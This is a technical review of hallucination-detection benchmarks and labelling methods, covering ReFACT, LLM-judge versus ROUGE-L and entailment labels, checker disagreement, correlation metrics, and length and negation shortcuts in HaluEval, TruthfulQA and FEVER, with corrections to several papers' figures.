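Wang and colleagues tested nine models without worked examples or access to outside sources. All nine date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show how today's models perform. Each table cell gives accuracy first, then F1 for the judging and comparing tasks or IoU for the locating tasks.

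| Model | Judging one | Comparing two | Locating a negation | Locating a replacement | Filling the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 51% / 0.53 | 53% / 0.34 | 13% / 0.13 | 10% / 0.10 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58% / 0.60 | 52% / 0.33 | 36% / 0.33 | 38% / 0.25 | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65% / 0.63 | 71% / 0.48 | 44% / 0.44 | 46% / 0.26 | 19% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71% / 0.72 | 56% / 0.54 | 61% / 0.46 | 46% / 0.29 | 24% |
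| Llama-3.2-1B | 49% / 0.39 | 50% / 0.27 | 0% / 0.00 | 8% / 0.04 | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% / 0.34 | 48% / 0.29 | 2% / 0.02 | 4% / 0.08 | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% / 0.73 | 50% / 0.39 | 69% / 0.61 | 13% / 0.24 | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% / 0.52 | 59% / 0.55 | 59% / 0.54 | 7% / 0.20 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 67% / 0.67 | 60% / 0.53 | 66% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.38 | 28% |

The paper's text gives GPT-4o's score for filling the blank as 47%, but its table gives 28%. The table must be right, because only 28% produces the reported average across tasks. Accuracy in the locating tasks must also give credit for some partial matches, because some of the reported average IoUs are lower than the accuracy. An exact match has an IoU of 1, so this couldn't happen if only exact matches counted.

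Even the best model on ReFACT, GPT-4o, averaged only 54% across five scores. Chance is 50% on only two of those scores, so a program that tossed a coin for those two and left the rest blank would average 20%. On single answers, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 71%. Both models did better than guessing, but neither is accurate enough to rely on as a checker.

F1 is a poor measure of performance on the judging task. Half of the answers are false, so a program that rejected every answer would have an F1 of 0.67, the same as GPT-4o. Models with similar accuracy can also make very different errors. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini are only five points apart in accuracy, but Llama-3.3-70B caught 90% of the altered answers and GPT-4o-mini caught only 41%. Llama-3.3-70B's precision of 0.62 implies that it also rejected about 55% of the originals, compared with about 18% for GPT-4o-mini.

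Wang and colleagues also tried SelfCheckGPT, which has a model answer several times and flags statements that vary between the answers as suspicious. With Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Asking the same model for a verdict worked much better.

### Whether comparing is harder than judging

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models find comparing two answers harder than judging one, and that this casts doubt on using them to grade other models. F1 is lower for comparisons in eight of the nine models (all but GPT-4o-mini), but the two F1 scores measure different things. The single-answer score treats false answers as positives, while the comparison score appears to be an average over the two possible replies, "A" and "B".

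That average also seems to be wrong. If both orders were equally common, average recall should be about the same as accuracy, but for five models, including Gemma-3-12B, it is only about two thirds as high. This is probably because the program counted unusable replies as a third label, with a recall of zero. Gemma-3-12B's F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.48, but its accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, so the fall in F1 is probably an artefact.

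Accuracy is a fairer basis for the comparison. Suppose a model reused its separate verdicts on the two versions. If it had rejected only one, it would pick the other, and if it had given both the same verdict, it would toss a coin. Let r be the share of altered answers that it rejects and f the share of originals. Its expected accuracy on pairs would be

½ + (r − f)/2

which is exactly its accuracy on single answers. A model that scores lower on pairs is therefore doing worse than it would by ignoring the chance to compare.

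By this standard, the conclusion holds for some models. Accuracy fell by 17 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 15 for Gemma-3-27B, 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Gemma-3-4B. It rose by 6 for Gemma-3-12B. For the other four models it changed by four points or less, and with 1,001 pairs, changes that small could easily be due to chance.

The order of the answers seems to explain much of the problem for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Their precision, recall and F1 are consistent with picking the same letter about nine times in ten, wherever the correct answer is. By the same calculation, GPT-4o was right about 90% of the time when it picked the other letter. Running every pair in both orders would reveal this bias. Gemma-3-27B chose between the letters much more evenly, so its 15-point fall must have another cause.

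The warning about grading applies mainly to models that judge truth without help. ReFACT does not test graders that, like SimpleQA's, compare each response with a reference answer.

### Size and type of error

In the conference version, *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026), 61% of the wrong locations that models marked were unrelated to the actual error, like "crab-eating frog" in the sample item. The pattern held for models from one billion to 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues infer that the models fail at a basic level to connect words with their meaning, and that scaling alone doesn't fix this.

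However, 61% is a share of the mistakes, and larger models often made far fewer mistakes. Accuracy at locating negations rose from 13% in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 61% in the largest, and accuracy at locating replacements rose from 10% to 46%. If 61% of each model's misses were unrelated to the error, the share of all items where the model chose an unrelated location fell from 53% to 24% for negations and from 55% to 33% for replacements. Size helped less in the Llama family, whose 70-billion-parameter model located 69% of negations but only 13% of replacements.

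The repository's summary of the results also describes replacements as much harder to detect than negations, citing GPT-4o's scores of 47% on replacements and 66% on negations. Those scores come from different tasks. The model has to pick one sentence from a short answer to locate a negation, but it has to find particular words, sometimes in several places, to locate a replacement.

The two categories also overlap. Changing "lose ability" to "gain ability" counts as a negation, and changing "equilibrium" to "disequilibrium" counts as a replacement, yet both edits reverse the meaning by changing one word. Asking models for the altered sentence in both categories would give a fairer comparison.

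### What forum answers can represent

r/AskScience answers are a good sample of how people explain science to the public. They respond to questions that someone really asked, cover about ten fields, and surround the error with true statements, as a chatbot's reply might. ReFACT is therefore more realistic than a list of isolated claims for testing whether a model can check a popular explanation.

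The votes are only weak evidence that an answer is true, though, since readers also reward jokes and fashionable topics. The reviewers removed some of those answers, but a sincere answer can still be oversimplified or out of date. One sample answer in the prompts attributes our ability to feel another person's pain to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when we act and when we watch someone else act. Neuroscientists dispute how much these cells contribute to empathy. The judging prompt tells the model to reject an answer if any part is inaccurate, so a well-informed model could lose points for rejecting an original like this one. GPT-4o rejected about a third of the originals. Specialists could check a sample of those to estimate how many of its "false alarms" were justified.

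The originals were also public long before these models existed. A model trained on them might recognise the wording, which would help it choose between two versions or fill a blank without judging the science.

ReFACT's errors all come from Gemma-2, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find its own errors easier to spot. The related Gemma-3-27B did best at judging single answers, but with only one source of errors, we can't tell whether this relationship helped. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* reduces this risk by having models from several families write the errors. It also found that models hallucinate especially often about numbers and dates, whereas ReFACT's prompt steers Gemma towards technical terms.

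ReFACT's errors are still artificial, even though people wrote the surrounding text. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) criticises an earlier dataset of deliberately falsified claims because it misses the errors that people are likely to make when they write, and the same objection applies to ReFACT.

Research papers differ even more from this material. A forum answer of about 130 words rarely has a methods section, a table of results or a confidence interval, so ReFACT can't test whether a model notices that a conclusion goes beyond the data. A flaw in a paper may also span several distant passages, as the prompts for *FLAWS* allow, whereas an error in ReFACT is always within a few lines of the rest of the text.

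## Deciding which answers are labelled false

A program inserted the false words in ReFACT, which left a record of them. When a model answers questions in its own words, its errors come with no such record, so a person or another program has to label each answer true or false.

| Labeller | Procedure | Cost | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Compare the answer's words with the reference and mark it false below a threshold | Almost nothing | Depends on the threshold |
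| Entailment model | Estimate whether the reference implies the answer | Low | Marks true answers false |
| LLM judge | Give a language model the question, reference and answer, and ask for a verdict | A small charge or some computing time per answer | Depends on the prompt and the judge |
| Person | Compare the answer with the reference and look up anything it doesn't settle | Slow, usually paid work | Probably misses fluent errors in unfamiliar subjects |
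| Expert | Check the answer against specialist knowledge and the literature | Highest, because few people qualify | Varies between experts |

Experts are often necessary in science, but they don't guarantee consistent labels, as the clinicians who judged Reddit health claims showed.

### Word overlap and entailment

ROUGE-L is a common measure of word overlap. A program finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, ignoring any words in between. If the series has L words, the answer m words and the reference n words, then

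ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Papers on detectors often mark an answer false if its word overlap with the reference answer scores below 0.3 or 0.5. Suppose the reference for the sotorasib question is "KRAS G12C". The wrong reply "KRAS G12D" shares one word with it and scores 2/4, or 0.5. The correct reply "KRAS G12C, a mutant protein found in some lung cancers" shares two words but is ten words long, so it scores 4/12, or 0.33. Because the wrong reply scores higher, no threshold can reject it and accept the correct one.

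In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found that ROUGE-L's most frequent mistake was rejecting correct but wordy answers. For example, a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it appeared in 1813. The reference was "1813", so the 12-word reply would score about 0.15. The wrong answer "23 episodes" would score higher, at 0.5, against the reference "24 episodes".

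An entailment model estimates the probability that one text implies another. It rejects any answer that goes beyond the reference. For example, the reference "Melbourne" doesn't imply that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. Strictly, it doesn't even imply that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, because a name alone is not a statement.

### Comparing labellers on 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues tested these methods on the same set of answers. They chose 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question.

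One person labelled all 900 answers under the factuality rule, finding 401 false and 499 true. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed on 271, which gives a kappa of 0.81.

Seven LLM judges labelled the same answers using two main prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, they had to flag any claim the reference didn't support, without using outside knowledge. Under the factuality prompt, they had to flag contradictions and false details, but not true additions.

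The table combines the results for the three models' answers and gives the kappa calculated from the combined counts. Figures before an arrow come from the faithfulness prompt, and figures after it come from the factuality prompt. The last three methods don't use a prompt.

| Labeller | True answers marked false (of 499) | False answers missed (of 401) | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
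| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 | 0.21 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 | 0.43 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 | 0.31 → 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 146 | 123 | 0.40 |
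| Entailment model | 468 | 6 | 0.04 |

The entailment model marked 863 of the 900 answers false, so its labels were nearly useless for judging factuality. By contrast, ROUGE-L missed almost half of the false answers because its thresholds were low, between 0.03 and 0.10. Valjakka and colleagues had chosen these thresholds to match the human labels as closely as possible.

ROUGE-L tends to label too many answers false at the common threshold of 0.3. Janiak and colleagues applied that threshold to Mistral-7B's answers to 3,610 questions from real Google searches. ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of the answers correct, while an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled 39.0% correct.

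Of the two strongest judges, GPT-5.4 was much more sensitive to the prompt. It marked 76% of the true answers false with the faithfulness prompt and 15% with the factuality prompt, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked 17% and 11% false. GPT-5.4 may have followed the faithfulness prompt more literally, so it isn't necessarily a worse judge. Testing this explanation would require human labels for faithfulness, which Valjakka and colleagues didn't collect.

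The factuality prompt was longer and included a decision tree, so the improvement might have come from its format. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a short factuality prompt and a long faithfulness prompt.

| Prompt | Short version, kappa | Long version, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factuality | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The rule in the prompt mattered much more than the prompt's length. The short factuality prompt had no decision tree, but it included the rule that true information absent from the reference is not a hallucination.

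Despite this improvement, all seven judges missed more false answers with the factuality prompt than before. A few easy examples are a poor test of a judge, since Llama-3-8B missed 65% of the false answers with this prompt after passing all six of the simple cases that Valjakka and colleagues used to check that the judges could follow it.

### Why judges reject true additions

Valjakka and colleagues measured how often judges reject an answer because it contains true additions that a short reference can't support. They took 140 answers that both human labellers had marked true and had a language model delete everything except the core answer, without changing or adding any words. After people checked the results, 138 pairs of original and shortened answers remained. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

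GPT-5-mini then judged both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It marked 73 of the full answers false, but only 32 of the shortened ones. For instance, it rejected the statement that the Yarra flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria", but accepted it without that clause. The verdict changed from false to true in 45 pairs and from true to false in four.

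Additions therefore explain many of the wrong labels, but 32 true answers were still labelled false without them. Shortening answers before judging them isn't a good general remedy, because it would also remove any false additions, which a benchmark of whole answers should detect.

### Detector scores under different labels

Janiak and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels affects the scores of published methods for detecting hallucinations. They scored six detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral-7B's answers to the Google questions, including the AUROC of a baseline that treats longer answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

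| Method | ROUGE-L labels | LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, ranks fifth with ROUGE-L labels and first with the judge's labels. Answer length does best with ROUGE-L labels because ROUGE-L penalises long answers. eRank and EigenScore, which use the model's internal activity, also tend to rise with length, so some of their apparent skill probably came from this shared length bias.

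Janiak and colleagues report a fall of up to 45.9%, but they divided the change by the lower score. That figure is for perplexity, whose score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, or by 31% of the original score. The effect also varies with the model. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, three of the six detectors had a higher average score with the judge's labels.

The judge's labels were better than ROUGE-L's, though far from perfect. Janiak and colleagues selected 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to bring out conflicts between the two methods, and three people checked them. Both methods caught 95.7% of the false answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked false were actually false, compared with 74% for the judge. Because of this selection, the figures don't estimate either method's accuracy on ordinary answers. A broader comparison, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues,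 2025), tested six groups of automatic measures on the output of 37 models, and GPT-4 as a judge gave the best overall results.

### Checkers that disagree about the same document

In grounded tests, a checker decides whether a document supports a claim. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five checkers' verdicts with human labels on 14 datasets, including summaries and long answers. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

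GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller model built for this task, both scored about 77%. But they often flagged different claims. On five of the datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them had flagged. Developers who study their model's errors with only one checker could therefore be misled about what those errors are.

Two checkers with nearly equal balanced accuracy can also make opposite mistakes. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while the smaller checker accepted 53% and rejected 67%.

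The choice of checker can greatly distort a model's measured error rate. People found at least one unsupported claim in 49% of one model's summaries of interviews. The figure was 19% with GPT-4 Turbo as the checker and 79% with MiniCheck-RoBERTa, although the two had almost identical balanced accuracies on the claims in that dataset (68.5% and 68.8%).

Godbole and Jia found two biases that would matter for scientific text:

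- The checkers often rejected supported claims that paraphrased the document heavily, and accepted unsupported ones that copied most of its words. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely resembled the source. A summary that copied a trial's result but reversed its direction could be hard for them to catch.
- Some checkers can read only a short passage at a time, so they may miss support that is spread across a document. When Godbole and Jia split documents into pieces of about 500 tokens, the share of supported claims that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected rose from 16% to 36% on a set of claims from Wikipedia. A conclusion that depends on both the methods and the results of a paper could cause the same problem.

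### High correlation with the wrong ranking

Developers sometimes justify an automatic checker by showing that the error rates it assigns to different systems correlate with those assigned by humans. They usually report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. This correlation can be very high even if the checker ranks the best systems incorrectly.

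| System | Error rate by human labels | Error rate by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% |
| B | 6% | 6% |
| C | 7% | 5% |
| D | 40% | 40% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.995, mostly because both methods give D a very poor score. But the checker reverses the order of the three good systems, so someone relying on it would choose C instead of A.

Kendall's τ measures the ranking itself. If n is the number of systems, C the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders, then

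τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In the example, three pairs are in the same order and three are reversed, so τ is 0.

In Godbole and Jia's results, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had an average Pearson correlation of 0.90 over six datasets, but its average τ was 0.67. On one dataset, the Pearson correlation was 0.83 and τ was 0.47. Six systems form 15 pairs, so a τ of 0.47 means that the checker put four pairs in the wrong order.

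Six systems are too few for precise correlations, and small differences in error rate may be due to chance, so Godbole and Jia also tested which differences were statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 20%, either missing a significant difference or finding one that the human labels didn't support. Neither reversed a significant difference. The checkers were therefore more reliable for separating good systems from bad ones than for choosing between systems of similar quality.

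### Better judges and calibration

The LLM judges in these two 2025 papers are old, and newer ones can do much better. On the 642 complete answers out of 900 in Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, with the factuality prompt, kappa with the main human labels was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.80 for GPT-5-mini and 0.79 for GPT-5.4. The second human labeller reached 0.83 on the complete answers in the smaller sample that both people labelled. For short general-knowledge answers, the best judges are therefore close to replacing a second human labeller.

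Agreement was lower on longer answers. The same three judges disagreed with the human labels on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. On the 258 answers cut off at the length limit, their kappas were 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the second person. Length may not explain the whole decline, because most of the cut-off answers came from TruthfulQA, where the two people also agreed least. Still, a paragraph of scientific text is usually longer than 96 tokens, so the results for short answers are weak evidence that a judge can label such a paragraph reliably.

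Another reply is that testers can calibrate a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a method in which people and the judge label the same sample of answers. The tester measures how often the judge is right about true answers and how often it is right about false ones, then uses these two rates to correct the judge's overall result.

Calibration works only if the sample resembles the answers under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares reusing the judge's measured error rates for every new model with a method that generally needs new human labels for each model. Reusing the rates saves labelling but assumes that they stay the same. Valjakka and colleagues' counts suggest that this assumption can fail badly. With the factuality prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 9% of Gemma-2-9B's true answers but 27% of Mistral-7B's.

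Godbole and Jia also had mixed results with calibration. Adjusting a checker's threshold on one system's human-labelled answers made its estimates of other systems' error rates more accurate on all four datasets. On one dataset, the average error in these estimates fell from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4. Correcting the estimates for the checker's known mistakes, without changing the threshold, made them less accurate on three of the four.

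An overall error rate, even when perfectly corrected, doesn't show which answers have the wrong label. It may be enough for comparing how often models err, but testing a detector requires knowing which answers are false.

### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 answers, of which 400 are false. An accurate detector flags exactly those 400, while a length-biased detector flags 380 of them and 120 long answers that are true.

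Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 120 true answers false. The table compares the results when these mistakes are random and when they fall on the same 120 long answers. Each detector either flags an answer or doesn't, so its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of true answers it leaves unflagged, both measured against the benchmark's labels.

| Detector | AUROC with correct labels | With 120 random mistakes | With mistakes on the 120 long answers |
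|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Length-biased | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Random labelling mistakes lower both scores but leave the accurate detector ahead. When the labeller shares a bias with the worse detector, that detector gets a nearly perfect score and overtakes the accurate one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that shared biases systematically distort AUROC rankings. Of the seven labelling methods they compared, LLM judges were the least biased by length. A larger benchmark with the same labelling bias would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

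## Checking whether a detector can score well without judging truth

A benchmark needs more than correct labels, because the wording of its answers can give the labels away. The true answers often come from one source, such as a reference work, and the false answers from another, such as a language model, so the two groups can differ in length or style. A surface shortcut is any such clue that lets a detector predict the label without judging truth, and this toy test contains two.

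| Question | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which organ makes insulin? | The pancreas | The liver makes insulin after each meal |
| Which metal is liquid at room temperature? | Mercury | Zinc, which melts at a low temperature |
| Do plants contain DNA? | Yes, in their cells | They do not |
| What carries oxygen in the blood? | Haemoglobin in red blood cells | Platelets |

Suppose a detector flags any answer that has more than five words or contains "not". It classifies seven of the eight answers correctly, missing only "Platelets", without using any biology or chemistry. Changing "liver" to "pancreas" in the first false answer would make it true, but the detector would still flag it.

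### Twenty-two detectors and a text-similarity control

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that shortcuts explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They compared 22 detection methods on six corpora of labelled answers, running all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other open models. Most of the methods use a model's internal activity, while others use its word probabilities or its answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

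In four of the corpora, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated, with labels added afterwards. Their control is a text-similarity score that has no access to the model, and they treat a detector's result as suspect if it is within 0.05 of the control's.

The table gives AUROCs for the control and three detectors. SAPLMA and DRIFT are supervised probes, small classifiers trained on labelled examples of a model's internal activity. SAPLMA, from 2023, uses the activity in one layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT measures how the activity changes between four layers.

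| Corpus | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Six of the 22 methods scored above 0.85 on HaluEval. When Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. On HaluBench, the two probes did well, but 13 of the 21 methods that could run on it scored below 0.70. On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, no better than chance.

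### How much of the study holds up

The formula for the control is

s = cos(tfidf(h), tfidf(r))

where h is the hallucinated answer and r the reference answer. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word weights, which are highest for words that are common in that text but rare in the collection. The cosine is 1 when two texts have the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none.

This formula gives one score to each pair of answers, so "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" would get the same score. If every question contributes both of its answers, the true and false answers have identical sets of scores and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Comparing each answer with the reference instead would give every true answer a score of 1, and the AUROC would be close to 1 on all four corpora. Neither reading produces AUROCs of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.71 on MedHallu, so the formula is not enough to reproduce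 the control.

Another flaw in the 0.05 rule is that it would treat even a perfect detector as suspect on HaluEval, where a score of 1.00 is only 0.02 above the control. A high control score means that a detector could score well through either knowledge or a shortcut, but it doesn't show which one the detector used.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about HaluEval in *Judging by the Cover*. They trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer: whether it starts with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long the words are and how often they repeat. The classifier never saw the question, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4% on HaluEval's question-answering part. The false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, even though the generation prompt limited length. Without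 the features for length and regularity, the AUROC fell to 0.544.

MedHallu, which is closer to scientific text, also has strong clues. It pairs conclusions from biomedical papers with false versions written by a model. The six features reached 0.821 there, and word count alone reached 0.710.

The study's prompts also depart from normal use of HaluEval by showing the model both answers. Li and colleagues showed a model one answer at a time, chosen at random from the true and false versions, and *aiXamine* (2025), a later evaluation suite, does the same. When Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the true answer for contrast, its accuracy on questions fell from 62.6% to 49.2%. Any leak that depends on seeing both answers therefore comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's setup, not from HaluEval. The length clue, however, is present even when a model sees only one answer.

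A detector may not use a shortcut even when one exists. ChatGPT scored 62.6%, while a rule based mainly on length would have scored about 94%, so ChatGPT wasn't relying on length. It had no labelled examples from which to learn that long answers were usually false. A probe trained on HaluEval can learn this from thousands of examples, so shortcuts are a much greater worry for trained detectors than for prompted models.

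HaluBench is a poor example of freely generated text. Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of its 14,900 items are exact copies from HaluEval, with the original labels, although *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark as a collection from real-world domains. The six features separate true from false on the copied items with an AUROC of 0.971. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu drew their 500 items from HaluBench at random, about two thirds came from HaluEval.

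The probes' 0.91 on HaluBench may therefore partly reflect length. The best probe needed only about 20 training examples, and DRIFT scored nearly as well with the smallest model (0.90 with 3.8 billion parameters) as with the 70-billion-parameter one (0.915). Both results are consistent with the probes detecting an easy clue such as length, but also with their detecting a signal of truth that is easy to read. Scoring the same items by word count would help to distinguish these explanations.

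The RAGTruth result has problems too. The paper's table lists an AUROC of 0.78, well outside the reported range, for a method that measures how much the model's internal activity varies over ten attempts at an answer. Another method has an AUROC of 0.39. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the scores come from the held-out fifth of the corpus, about 100 answers, useless detectors would score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62 by chance, so the study could easily have missed a weak but real signal.

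The answers that people labelled for RAGTruth also predate Llama-3.3-70B, so the probes measured Llama's activity while it processed another model's text. That activity may contain little trace of Llama's uncertainty about its own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* reports better results on models' own short answers for detectors that need no labelled training data. One such detector, semantic entropy, averaged 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.73 for Mistral-7B over three datasets, with five worked examples in the prompt and labels from an LLM judge.

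Answer length alone scored an average of 0.67 and 0.69 in the same tests, so wrong answers tend to be longer even when nobody has planted an error. Length can be a real symptom of error in natural text, but a detector that relies on it will miss short, confident wrong answers, and it is worth using only if it scores higher than a word count.

Most importantly, none of the 22 methods explicitly compares an answer with its source. RAGTruth labels record whether retrieved documents support an answer, so comparing the two is the obvious way to check it. Lynx, the detector that Ravi and colleagues released with HaluBench, does this with a language model that reads the question, document and answer together and gives a verdict. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a comparison of several families of detector, found that checking against evidence became highly competitive when reference information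 was available. Li and colleagues (2023) similarly found that supplying relevant facts raised ChatGPT's accuracy on HaluEval questions from 62.6% to 76.8%. The RAGTruth result is therefore a reason to doubt detectors that use only internal activity or repeated answers, but it provides very little evidence about a checker that reads the paper a summary came from.

### Removing predictable pairs from TruthfulQA

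Namjoo and colleagues also audited the newer version of TruthfulQA, which offers one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. Their six features identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Most of the signal came from negation, and without the two negation features the AUROC fell to 0.592. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, because the questions ask about popular myths and the truth is often that nothing happens.

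Their cleaning method, Audit-Prune, works like this:

1. Train the six-feature classifier on all the pairs.
2. Give each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the clues.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain, and repeat until the AUROC is no higher than 0.53.
4. Put back any removed pair that doesn't push the AUROC above 0.53 again.

The score for pair i is

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| × |Δᵢ_f|, summed over the features f for which Δᵢ_f has the same sign as the average difference

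Here β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f, and Δᵢ_f is the standardised difference in that feature between the true and false answers in pair i. Suppose true answers generally have more negations and more words. In one pair, the true answer is 2 units higher on negations, which have a weight of 0.8, and 1 unit lower on length, which has a weight of 0.2. The pair's score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Length adds nothing because the true answer in this pair is shorter than the false one, contrary to the general pattern.

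The method left 476 pairs, on which the classifier's AUROC was 0.528 and its accuracy 52.2%. It removed pairs unevenly across categories, keeping only three of nine in science, three of 16 in nutrition and 31 of 55 in health. The cleaned set is therefore even less useful than the original for judging a model's knowledge of science.

Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models, most of them small, on the full and cleaned sets. The rank correlation was 0.915, which is weak evidence that the shortcuts did no harm. The cleaned set is 60% of the full one, so the two scores share most of their questions. The models also range from a tiny one released in 2019 to one with 14 billion parameters, and such large differences in ability show up after almost any change to a test. Random subsets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961. A rank correlation also doesn't measure changes in level, so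 it would be 1 even if cleaning lowered every model's score by ten points.

Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on nine models' representations of the TruthfulQA answers. They then tested them on 131 new pairs with the usual clues reversed, so that the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra words. The classifier using Llama-3.2-3B was right on 26.7% of pairs after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the figures were 42.7% and 63.4%. Training on the cleaned set produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the nine classifiers. On 131 naturally written pairs, none changed significantly. Training on the full set had evidently taught several classifiers to use an answer's style, and cleaning reduced the problem without eliminating it.

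### Predicting the label from the claim alone

Fact-checking datasets test whether a system can tell if a piece of evidence supports a claim, so a system without the evidence should do no better than guessing. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, tested this on FEVER, whose claims people wrote by altering statements from Wikipedia. A classifier given only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label. It was only about eight percentage points behind a leading system that also used the evidence.

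Negation was again the main clue, but in FEVER it was a sign that a claim was false. Refuted claims contained 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data, 90% of those of "yet to" and 88% of those of "failed to". A detector that learned this pattern from FEVER would tend to reject true answers in TruthfulQA.

The classifier might instead have used general knowledge to identify some false claims. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice, once with word representations that carry some general knowledge and once with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% with the random representations, so the wording of the claims explains most of the success.

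They also built a test in which the claim alone doesn't help a system predict whether it is supported or refuted. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair stating a contrary fact, for instance that Tim Roth is an American actor instead of an English one. Matching both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four combinations, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on this test. Part of that drop may be because some of the invented evidence contradicts what a model has learned about the world.

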